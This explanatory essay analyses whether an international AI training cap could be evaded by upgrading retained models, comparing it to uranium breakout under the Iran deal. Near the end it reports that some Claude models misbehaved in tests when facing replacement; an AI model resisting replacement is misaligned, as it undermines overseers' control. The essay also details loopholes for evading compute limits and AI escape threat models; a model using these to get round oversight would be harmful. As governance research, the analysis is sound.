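# Breakout from a training cap by upgrading existing AI models

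## What a training cap leaves in place and what breakout means

A training cap is an agreed limit on the computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Some researchers want states to adopt one by treaty because they fear that more capable AI could escape human control, or help people make biological weapons or carry out damaging cyberattacks. Such a cap would apply to future models, but retained models, meaning those that developers trained before the cap took effect and whose files they kept, could stay in use. A state or company that wanted to get round the cap could therefore improve a retained model instead of starting from nothing. The value of the cap depends heavily on how much, and how quickly, retained models could be improved.

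### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing nodes arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. They determine how the model behaves, and a developer can store and copy them like any other file. To train the model, an algorithm measures how far the network's output falls short and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall.

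Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge that later stages put to use.

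Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which this took only 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it spreads the best existing abilities without directly extending them.

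Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its weights. The same weights can still give better or worse results, depending on how much computation the user uses. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computing time. Users can also add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, a memory, repeated attempts at a task or other AI agents to work with. Neither scaffolding nor a cleverly worded prompt changes the weights.

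A training cap limits the steps that change a model's weights, but not the steps that leave them unchanged. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because generating the model's attempts is inference and only the later adjustment of the weights is training. Earlier progress came largely from bigger models and bigger pretraining runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Someone with a retained model would use these methods to upgrade it.

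### What a cap forbids and what it leaves

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt to AI development. The draft bans training runs above a set number of FLOP, the arithmetic operations developers use to measure training. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters (its weights), which includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting. Any further training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training, for which the draft sets a separate, lower limit.

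A training cap leaves much in place, including the weights of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that in mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained above their limit for new runs. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The draft's premise is that nobody can stop people from using such models, but states can stop large modifications to them.

The chips also remain, because they are needed to run the retained models, but data centres can use AI chips for training as well as inference. The draft requires the chips to be moved to monitored sites instead of scrapped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this would let a defector move quickly. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more without existing chips and the industry that makes them. They accept the risk to preserve the safe use of existing AI.

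Skilled people and known methods are even harder to remove. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, which makes it feasible to keep track of them. Their draft would forbid these people to continue the dangerous part of the research, but they would still have their knowledge. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computation alone would not stop progress either, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the low end, a limit fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year unless the research stops as well.

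No such cap is in force in December 2026. If states agreed on one now, it would leave in place the strongest existing models, both the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, and the best open-weight models, copies of which are already widely held.

Even for people who favour a cap, it matters how much someone could improve these models through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, scaffolding and heavier use of inference, without a new pretraining run. Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop a system that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. The regime he describes allows existing models to keep running because he judges that they do not meet this definition. If a modest amount of further training would make one of them dangerous, that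 model does meet the definition, and his reason for leaving it in use fails.

### Breakout and the Iran nuclear deal

In arms control, breakout is a move from what an agreement permits to the capability the agreement exists to prevent. The best-known case concerns uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain one. Most power reactors need fuel with up to about 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers want about 90% or more. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium in gas form and drawing off the slightly heavier uranium-238. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) records a usage in which breakout means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, and breakout time is how long that would take.

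Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the agreement between Iran and six major powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. Over the same period it would hold less than 300 kilograms of that material, measured as uranium hexafluoride gas, and would sell any excess abroad or dilute it to the natural level. For 10 years it would also keep no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Before the deal Iran would have needed two to three months to break out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The limits raised that to at least a year, for at least a decade. Negotiators wanted the year so that there would be time "to generate an international response", according to the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal. A breakout time is long or short only relative to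 this response window, the time that other parties have to act once they detect the attempt.

It may seem odd to ration material that cannot explode. The physicist John Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, works through the arithmetic that explains it. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend only on the concentrations going in and coming out, whatever the machine. His figures for one kilogram of uranium at 93% are these:

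| Starting material | Kilograms needed | Work still to do (SWU) | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 232 | 202 | none |
| Reactor fuel, 5% | 19.7 | 58 | 71% |
| Highly enriched uranium, 60% | 1.55 | 5.3 | 97% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 93% is done by the time it reaches 5%, a concentration still too low for a weapon. The effort goes into removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 142 kilograms of it for each kilogram of uranium-235, and at 5% only 19 kilograms are left.

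According to *Uranium Enrichment* (2025), a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a plant with nearly 6,000 early centrifuges could make about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, or about 180 kilograms from uranium already enriched to 3.5%. One bomb takes about 25 kilograms, so starting with the enriched uranium cuts the wait from seven or eight months to seven weeks.

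This is why the deal restricted the stockpile as well as the machines. The 300 kilograms of gas it permitted contained 202 kilograms of uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). By Holdren's equations, and his assumption that the waste is 0.3% uranium-235, enriching that uranium to 93% would yield only about 7 kilograms. Iran would have had to enrich the rest of the material for a first bomb starting from natural uranium.

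The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by May 2025 American intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week". The return of United Nations sanctions in September 2025 effectively ended the agreement, as Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) recounts. In a detail that bears on AI, State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that even a full return to the limits would no longer have restored the one-year margin, because Iran had meanwhile learned to operate better centrifuges. Shipping Iran's uranium abroad would not have removed that experience.

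Breakout time covers only making the material for a weapon. It leaves out building the weapon, which American agencies thought would take Iran about another year, though work on both could proceed at once. It also assumes that a cheating country would use declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly notice. But all six countries that inspectors caught breaking their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had used secret facilities, a route that NTI calls "sneak-out".

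### How well the comparison fits AI

A retained model resembles a stock of enriched uranium because the most expensive step is already done. Whoever upgrades it skips months of pretraining on a huge number of chips. By this analogy, a cap that restricted only new pretraining would be like a deal that limited Iran's centrifuges but let it keep any amount of uranium, enriched to any level.

The 71%, though, has no counterpart in AI. Enrichment work has a physical unit and a known finishing point, and the centrifuges that take uranium to 5% can take it the rest of the way. Nobody has an equivalent unit for AI capability. Scher and colleagues concede that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, and they limit computation only because it is a proxy that inspectors can measure. Post-training is also a different process from pretraining. It might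 bring a retained model to a dangerous level with a small fraction of the original computation, or it might stall well short however much computation is used. Finding out which requires experiments on actual models, because the answer can't be inferred from the uranium figures.

In two other respects the comparison makes AI look easier to contain than it is. The first is that AI models can be copied. A kilogram of uranium is in one place, inspectors can weigh it, and a bomb uses it up. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and costs next to nothing to copy. He adds that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of just a few. A state can prove that it has handed over its uranium, but according to Barnett nobody has found a way to prove that no copy of a file survives.

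The second is that a model can help build its successor. Breakout time is roughly the work remaining divided by the rate of work. For uranium, the rate depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges, and partly enriched uranium does not speed them up. An AI model that writes training code, designs experiments or finds better algorithms raises the rate at which its owner can improve it. Suppose, for illustration, that an upgrade would take 12 months at a steady pace, but each completed quarter of the work makes the rest go one and a half times as fast. The four quarters then take 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 months, or a little over 7 months. Even if no one had hidden any chips, inspectors who had planned for a year would have nearly five months less to respond.

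## The case for keeping existing models and limiting further training

People who would keep existing models fear systems that nobody has built yet, above all artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They regard today's models as useful and tolerably safe, and want an agreement that stops anyone from building much stronger ones, whether from scratch or by upgrading existing models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out this position in legal detail, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasoning behind the treaty's thresholds.

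### What the draft agreement allows

The draft treats a training run according to its size and according to whether it creates a new model or changes an existing one.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Pretraining a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1e22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 1e22 to 1e23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 1e23 to 1e24 | Needs approval | Banned |
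| Above 1e24 | Banned | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025, took about 4e24 and 5e24 FLOP to train. MIRI estimates that a 1e24 run costs around a million dollars, so a 1e23 run would cost roughly $100,000 at the same rate. The largest lawful round of further training for DeepSeek-R1 would use about a fortieth of the computation used to train it originally.

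The lower limit covers any training of an older model, even if it looks like pretraining. Otherwise a company could train an old model on a vast amount of new text, call it a new pretraining run and claim the limit that is ten times higher. Chips also work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. To prevent companies from exploiting this, the draft counts either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

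To get approval for a training run above 1e22 FLOP, the government concerned must hand over the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The treaty's technical agency can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It can also grant exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

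A run of this size may use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI expects the list to cover methods that existed before the agreement, so that a newer algorithm in the training code would be a sign of illegal research. The list matters for upgrades because better methods produce larger gains from a fixed allowance of computation. *Article IV*, a looser text on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits but no such list. It also treats a lack of response from the inspectorate within 30 days as approval.

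No comparable restriction applies to running old models, including those trained with more than 1e24 FLOP. Inspectors would watch the data centres mainly to confirm that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training.

### Why keep the models

MIRI would keep existing models mainly because it does not think current frontier models are "yet dangerous in the relevant sense". It worries most about superintelligence and other catastrophic abilities, and it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Forbidding models that don't raise that risk substantially would waste a great deal of value.

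MIRI is somewhat uneasy about this judgement. In the same document, it warns that frontier models may be close to some of the abilities it fears. It says AI companies can no longer rule out that models could substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and it cites anecdotal evidence that models are speeding up AI development inside the companies. It adds that existing tests are a poor guide to what models can do.

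Scher and colleagues also say when their approach would no longer be enough. If someone trains a model that could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, they write, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". The same holds for a model that can automate much of AI development. They assessed the models in use in August 2025. A cap adopted now would retain stronger models, so anyone who relies on their argument today has to repeat the assessment.

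A second reason is political. Scher and colleagues offer continued access to AI as part of the incentive for states to join. Members could own and use AI chips under supervision, while exports of chips to non-members would face a presumption of denial. A government would have to give up the next generation of models but not the services its businesses and citizens already use. Scher and colleagues describe the plan as a balance between political viability and effectiveness, and acknowledge that they may not have found the right one.

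The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 are cited as evidence that states can accept limits below what they already possess, but both are poor precedents for this part of the plan. The naval treaty made the powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than four thousand warheads. The AI draft would not require the destruction of any existing model above the limit. A separate proposal is for states to at least destroy the strongest weights still in private hands.

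Finally, training is easier to police than use. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that only run one. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, so that the chips could still run models but not train them effectively. There is no such physical difference between harmless and dangerous requests to a model. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor inference, and they expect it to become harder, perhaps impossible, as models improve. If inference is safe enough to leave unmonitored, a treaty can be less intrusive because inspectors only have to detect training.

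### The weak point in the numbers

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI calls its limits a gamble. It is betting that 1e24 FLOP is too little if developers have only the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement, and that 1e22 FLOP is too little even with algorithms people discover illegally afterward. As a precaution, it recommends keeping new models below today's frontier.

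Neither bet covers an upgraded model. The allowance of 1e23 FLOP comes on top of pretraining that may have used many times the limit for new models. If further training of the best retained model works at all, the result will be better than today's best model in at least some respects, which is what the precaution is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues don't derive the 1e23 figure, and MIRI says it is unsure about the effect of post-training on performance. Experiments are needed to find out whether 1e23 FLOP could produce a large gain.

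Under the draft treaty, the technical agency may test models produced by declared training, including declared further training of old models. If the results are alarming, the agency's head can immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that requires the agreement of the treaty's executive council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Lowering the limits would stop the next upgrade, but the model that caused the alarm would already exist, and if its owner had published the weights, there would also be an unknown number of copies.

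### The breakout objection and the reply

Scher and colleagues concede the most damaging objection, which is that the surviving chips could let a defector move quickly. But they are "optimistic" that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce it, would be enough.

Several provisions give some grounds for that optimism. Other states can watch the declared sites that hold the chips and, if necessary, disable them. The executive council may restrict annual chip production so that nobody builds up a surplus. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the data centres of a state that is trying to build superintelligence. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its larger chip clusters abroad or permanently disable them.

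All of these measures act on hardware. The withdrawal article mentions chips and chipmaking equipment but not model weights, so a departing state could keep its best models. It would then need only enough chips to upgrade them, a smaller and less conspicuous target than the data centres needed to train a frontier model from scratch. The reply is therefore stronger against a new training programme than against upgrading a model the state already has.

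The authors' plan assumes that large gains in ability will continue to need large training runs, but they see OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an early sign that this may not last. They believe the agreement would probably work if states adopted it soon, but delay could undermine it. An innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be "a major risk", and it might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold. If a discovery did the same for fine-tuning, a lawful 1e23 run would accomplish what takes 7.2e23 today.

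This is why the draft restricts research as well as computation. Keeping existing models is much safer if the methods for upgrading them stop improving. The 1e23 limit can't prevent a breakout by itself, so the case for it depends heavily on states being able to enforce the research restriction.

### Existing models under Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a plan that also leaves existing models in service but arranges the pause differently. In Plan A, which is presented as a year-by-year scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

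*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan that begins with a temporary worldwide pause on all new training runs, probably under "inference-only verification", a check that data centres are running models and not training them. Existing systems remain available for inference, commercial products and safety research, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

An inference-only rule, under which the chips in a data centre may only run models, would be stricter than MIRI's. It would ban fine-tuning and reinforcement learning there, with no allowance of 1e23 FLOP. Inspectors would not have to measure each run, since any training would be a violation. But developers could no longer make harmless adaptations, such as training an old model on a hospital's own records.

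Plan A halts further training only while governments negotiate, then resumes it under joint supervision. It predicts that any treaty will eventually collapse, as arms-control treaties have, and aims to use the time before then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, describes a shared limit on AI ability that both powers raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop again, at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and spend about ten years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The models kept at that second stop would be far more capable than any that MIRI proposes to keep, so Plan A relies on close control of how they run, inside data centres built to stop them from escaping.

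Plan A recommends that developers publish their research but not the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could use those weights to start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. In the default course of Plan A's scenario, AI advances from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. Publishing the research still has a drawback, since anyone who stole the weights would also have access to the best published methods for upgrading the model.

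A breakout would also require hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a state using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. An estimate like this depends on the starting point, because a state that has a copy of a strong model has less left to do than one that starts with nothing.

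The plan's main deterrent against open defection again targets hardware. Each power would build its new data centres in a country where its rival could easily seize them, so that the owner would destroy them if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the United States could remove its weights and algorithms before anyone destroyed the buildings. MIRI's withdrawal clause has the same gap.

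In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter who finds Plan A much too permissive and wants a blanket ban on new models would still let companies run those already in wide use. The commenter thinks these models "probably won't contribute to a loss of human control", however people combine or configure them. This claim covers scaffolding but doesn't address further training.

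### Counting repeated runs

MIRI's approach permits some further training, so inspectors must be able to determine how much a given model has received. The draft bans "any post-training run" above 1e23 FLOP. Suppose a company trains a retained model with 9e22 FLOP and later starts a new run of the same size from the saved weights. After twelve such runs, it has used 1.08e24 FLOP, nearly eleven times the limit, although no single run has exceeded it.

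Scher and colleagues' commentary describes the limits as applying to "the total operations used to train an AI", which suggests a running total instead. Taken literally, that can't work for retained models. DeepSeek-R1 was already at four times the limit for new models before the draft was written, so any further training would be illegal, although MIRI expressly allows some. For a running total to work, it would have to start from zero on the day the agreement took effect, and no article of the draft provides for that.

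In practice, inspectors would notice the company in this example. Each of its runs is above 1e22 FLOP and so needs approval, and the American or Chinese inspectors could refuse the third or fourth. The technical agency can also halt a "class of training runs", and the draft prohibits research into training methods designed to evade the limits.

Small runs are harder to catch. Twelve runs of 9e21 FLOP add up to 1.08e23, which is above the limit for a single run, and none of them needs to be reported. If they took place in a declared data centre, inspectors could still add them up from the operator's records. But the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitored sites, and by its figures a cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 1e22 operations. In ten or eleven weeks, its owner could give a retained model more training than the draft allows in one run by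 splitting the work into weekly runs, each lawful on a literal reading.

MIRI acknowledges that counting FLOP still involves ambiguities and refers to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), among others, for the details. The simplest fix for repeated runs is to record, for each set of weights, the total of all training since the agreement began, including the training of any earlier version it descends from. The 1e23 limit would apply to that total. If a developer trained two copies separately and then merged them, the merged model's total would be the sum of both. This looks workable for a closed model in a declared data centre, but for an open-weight model, inspectors would have to rely on the owner's account of what had happened to the file before they saw it.

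Reinforcement learning needs its own rule. Under the natural reading of the draft, the cap covers the whole process, including the computation the model spends on its attempts. But a developer could split the process in two, first running the model on a million problems and keeping the successful answers, then fine-tuning it on those answers. The first step looks like ordinary use. If it took, for example, nine-tenths of the computation, a project of 1e24 FLOP would be recorded as a 1e23 FLOP training run. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the computation that produced the training data as part of the training.

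### Distillation, expansion and reuse

Distillation raises the same problem between two models. A developer trains a new model on answers from a retained model, and generating those answers counts as inference. Because the new model is newer than the agreement, its pretraining may use up to 1e24 FLOP, ten times the limit for changing the retained model directly. The new model also benefits from the much larger amount of computation used to train the retained model.

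There are three obvious ways to count the computation behind a model trained on another model's answers. Counting only the new model's own training ignores what it gained from the teacher model. Adding the computation that generated the answers is fairer, and feasible where both models are in monitored data centres, but it still leaves out the teacher's pretraining, the source of most of the value. Adding that pretraining as well would put nearly every such project over 1e24 and so amount to a ban. It would also catch developers who had unknowingly used AI-written text, since so much of it is now on the internet.

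The approved list may be a better way to control distillation, or training on another model's answers, than compute calculations. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes "data generation", so the technical agency could leave distillation off the list or allow it only for narrow purposes. Inspectors have access to the training data and could look for it. This would work only for runs above 1e22 FLOP, because smaller runs don't have to follow the list. The gap matters less for breakout, because distillation can exceed the best retained model only when the developer also selects or improves the answers.

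In model expansion, a developer adds layers to a trained network or widens its existing ones, then continues training. The larger network keeps much of what the original had learned. Reuse is similar, except that the developer puts only some of the old weights into a new design. In both cases, inspectors would have to decide whether the result is an old model with a limit of 1e23 FLOP or a new one with a limit of 1e24 FLOP.

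The draft's definitions support either answer. Training "performed on an AI created before this Agreement" is post-training, which suggests the lower limit for a network made largely of old weights. But pretraining is the run in which a model's parameters are "initially optimized", and the weights a developer adds are being optimized for the first time. If the higher limit applied, a company could add a few layers to the strongest retained model and get ten times the allowance. A sensible fix would be to treat any model that starts with weights from before the agreement as an old model, whatever its final size. That would be strict towards someone who reuses a small component, such as the part of a network that processes images, but the technical agency could use its power to grant exemptions in those cases.

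### Prompting and scaffolding

Any method of counting training will miss improvements that involve no training. The draft excludes prompting, and the same logic excludes scaffolding. A state could let a retained model make a thousand attempts at each problem without using any of its 1e23 training allowance.

Scher and colleagues are aware of this. In their commentary, they suggest that someone might discover a way of prompting that makes an old model "perform much better on some critical evaluation metric", and they want the technical agency to watch for it. But the article itself lets the agency require tests only of models that come out of declared training. This excludes a retained model that nobody has trained since the agreement began, even if new software has made it much more capable.

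The restrictions on research have a similar mismatch. The commentary would prohibit work on better algorithms for both inference and training, while the article refers specifically to methods for training general-purpose systems. Under the broader version, people could keep using their existing scaffolding but could not lawfully develop much better kinds. Inspectors would then be looking for a few programmers writing ordinary software, with no large training run to reveal them.

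## The case for destroying the strongest weights

One view is that governments should destroy the weights of any model that its owner could upgrade into a dangerous one before anyone could intervene, even if the model is harmless now. Scher and colleagues would instead keep existing models because they consider them safe to run.

Few people have argued publicly for destroying the strongest weights. The fullest case is an essay published online in September 2026, written quickly to get the idea out before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

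### A limit measured in time

The essay starts with the usual ways to define a pause. Governments could freeze every company at its present level, or let the others catch up with the leader and then stop. They could also ban particular dangerous abilities, or cap the chips one owner may hold or the computation used in one training run. The author would rather base the limit on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. The limit should be low enough for others to catch the team before it gets there, which was also the logic of the Iran nuclear deal.

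The essay counts two abilities as dangerous. One is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself without human help. The other is the ability to carry out a biological attack on people, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus. The breakout time is the time needed to reach whichever ability comes first. If self-improvement were two years away but a few weeks of fine-tuning could produce the biological ability, the breakout time would be a few weeks.

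The author expects the step from 80% to 100% of the way to danger to take less time than the step from 60% to 80%, because models help to build their successors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a formal model of a pause between two rival countries, gives illustrative numbers for a scale that runs from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, covering the whole scale takes 18 months, and the first half takes about 15 of them. A cap at the halfway mark would therefore leave only about three months at that speed, which makes it less cautious than it might look.

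The essay's target is a breakout time of two to three years. The author wants the true figure to be at least one year, so that slow human institutions can react, and thinks any estimate could be badly wrong. A pause designed for a three-year breakout time might really give one year, and a pause designed for one year might give four months. If estimates could be three times too long, as both examples assume, a pause designed for two years might give only eight months, so the target would have to be three years to ensure at least one.

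In September the author thought full self-improvement was one to two years away at the current pace. On that estimate, a freeze at the frontier would miss the target or barely reach it. The author therefore proposes destroying at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos/Fable 5.1. The author doesn't believe GPT-6 can improve itself unaided, but expects it to speed up research toward full self-improvement. The author admits choosing these models on gut instinct, and grants that a pause could permit GPT-6 with less room for error.

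Both companies have since released newer versions, and the argument applies at least as strongly to those. A treaty that listed models by name would soon be out of date. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the 1991 START treaty followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. A limit expressed as time would last longer, though someone would have to keep estimating which models it covered.

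### Trading models against chips

Breakout time also depends on how many chips the violator has, so governments can lengthen it by reducing the number of chips instead of destroying models. For example, the essay suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

Gan's equations show how such a trade might work. They make the pace of research proportional to the square root of the number of chips devoted to it, so quadrupling the chips doubles the pace. They also assume that research becomes ten times as productive between the bottom of the scale and the top. If the danger point is the top of the scale and the number of chips stays constant, the time remaining is proportional to (10^−F − 0.1) / √C, where F is the permitted model's position on the scale, from 0 to 1, and C is the number of chips. The table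 compares other positions with a cap at the halfway mark.

| Permitted model's position | Breakout time if chips stay the same | Chips allowed if breakout time must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 70% | 49% |
| 70% | 46% | 21% |
| 80% | 27% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% | 1.4% |

Low on the scale, the trade is close to the essay's guess of a halving. Near the top, cutting chips is a poor substitute for deleting the model, because almost any permitted number of chips would be too many. The percentages are only as reliable as the assumptions Gan chose for the scenario. But the pattern holds whenever better models speed up research and extra chips bring diminishing returns, so the case for destroying a model grows stronger the closer it is to being dangerous.

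### Lowering the limit, and the floor beneath it

Under the proposal, an authority could tighten the limit while the pause is in force. Suppose the best permitted model is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority should then consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and making Model 7 the new maximum. This is a toy example, since efficiency and ability aren't the same thing. If someone instead published the weights of a model above the limit, the authority couldn't recall them, so it should reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold.

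Gan's model suggests the limit would need tightening even if nobody leaked anything. It assumes computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during a pause. After two years there would be sixteen times as much, and research would go four times as fast, so a breakout time of three years at signing would have shrunk to nine months. A treaty could avoid this by freezing the supply of chips. Otherwise it would have to keep removing models.

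The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no comparable power over models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), either the United States or China can veto even a lasting change to a training threshold. Ordering a deletion would be a harder decision than lowering a threshold, because it would take away something a member already owned. If the same veto applied, the owner's government could block the order.

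Destroying the best closed models moves everyone's starting point back, including that of competitors who train on those models' answers, but no further than the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. In the essay's example, that model is Model 5, so the authority could tighten the limit three times, from Model 8 down to Model 5. After that, its only remaining option would be to cut chips.

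The floor also limits what deletion can achieve today. The author put the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the closed ones. Adding that gap to the one or two years still to go gives between a year and a half and about two years and eight months at the September pace. A narrower gap would add less time. Deletion alone would therefore reach the two-year minimum only on the more optimistic assumptions, and chip restrictions would have to make up any shortfall.

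### Models that someone could make dangerous

Barnett does not propose deletion, but he gives the argument a firmer basis. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes systems that someone could modify into dangerous ones, and he warns that a regime that permits the development or release of any such system may lose the option of restraint later. Inspectors therefore can't determine whether a model is safe to keep by testing only its current form, because they also need to know what it could be modified to do.

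The definition sets no limit on how much modification counts. Read literally, it would cover almost any base model, since a developer with enough chips and time might train nearly any of them to be dangerous. Under the breakout rule, a model counts if a developer could make it dangerous before others could notice and respond.

The case for keeping a model then depends heavily on how much computation and research it would take to upgrade it. If the 1e23 FLOP of further training that Scher and colleagues' draft allows were enough to give a retained model one of the feared abilities, anyone who held the weights could add that ability in one lawful training run. If the upgrade needed a thousand times as much computation and several years of research, the argument for keeping the model would still hold.

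This conclusion goes further than Barnett does. He would still permit inference on existing systems, which he says would make restraint cheaper and easier to accept politically. If developers created a dangerous model, he would monitor how people ran it, since he thinks nobody could verify its deletion.

### Others who would delete weights

Most proposals for a pause would restrict future training, not existing models. PauseAI, a campaign group, would allow developers to train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model from 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. Because the limit applies to training, it would not cover the stronger models that have already been in use for years.

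Deletion has appeared in company policy, however. In its scaling policy of May 2025, since replaced, Anthropic said it would delete a model's weights if the model needed stronger security than the company could provide, even with temporary measures. It expected this to be rare. The policy also included a margin in its safety tests in case someone stole or fine-tuned a model in the following months and made it dangerous. This scenario is close to breakout, but the margin covered only techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", not those available to a state with its own data centres.

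Six months later, however, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of any it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It repeated the commitment in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, after retiring that model in January 2026.

Haggstrom, a critic of this promise, comes closest to being a second advocate of deletion. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that a model already in service turns out to be extremely capable at building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Keeping the weights could then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or the AI might escape by copying itself. Haggstrom concludes that the company shouldn't have made the commitment. This supports destroying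 a model that people have found to be dangerous. The September essay goes further and proposes destroying models that are only close to being dangerous.

### Lost benefits

Destroying the strongest models would deprive people of tools they already rely on, and an episode in June 2026 gives some idea of how they would react. Masnick and Gellis (2026) report that Anthropic shut off access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models late on a Friday, after someone found a way round their safeguards and the Trump administration placed export controls on them. Anthropic had been offering Mythos to vetted organisations for finding and repairing security flaws. By Monday, according to BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026), a group of leading security experts was urging the administration to relax the limits. Anthropic still had the weights and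 could restore access if the limits were lifted, but a deletion could not be reversed.

If the strongest weights were destroyed, users would still have the best open-weight models, so they would lose only the closed models' advantage over those. In cybersecurity, attackers would lose that advantage too, but only if every copy were destroyed. A government or criminal group that kept one would have a better tool than any defender had.

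Anthropic's reasons for preserving models point to further drawbacks of deletion. Researchers can still learn from old models, and some of that work is safety research, which a pause is supposed to give people time to do. In tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so a policy of deletion might provoke the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Haggstrom answers that nobody should deploy an AI that people are afraid to provoke. This is sensible advice for developers, but it doesn't help a government that already has such a model running.

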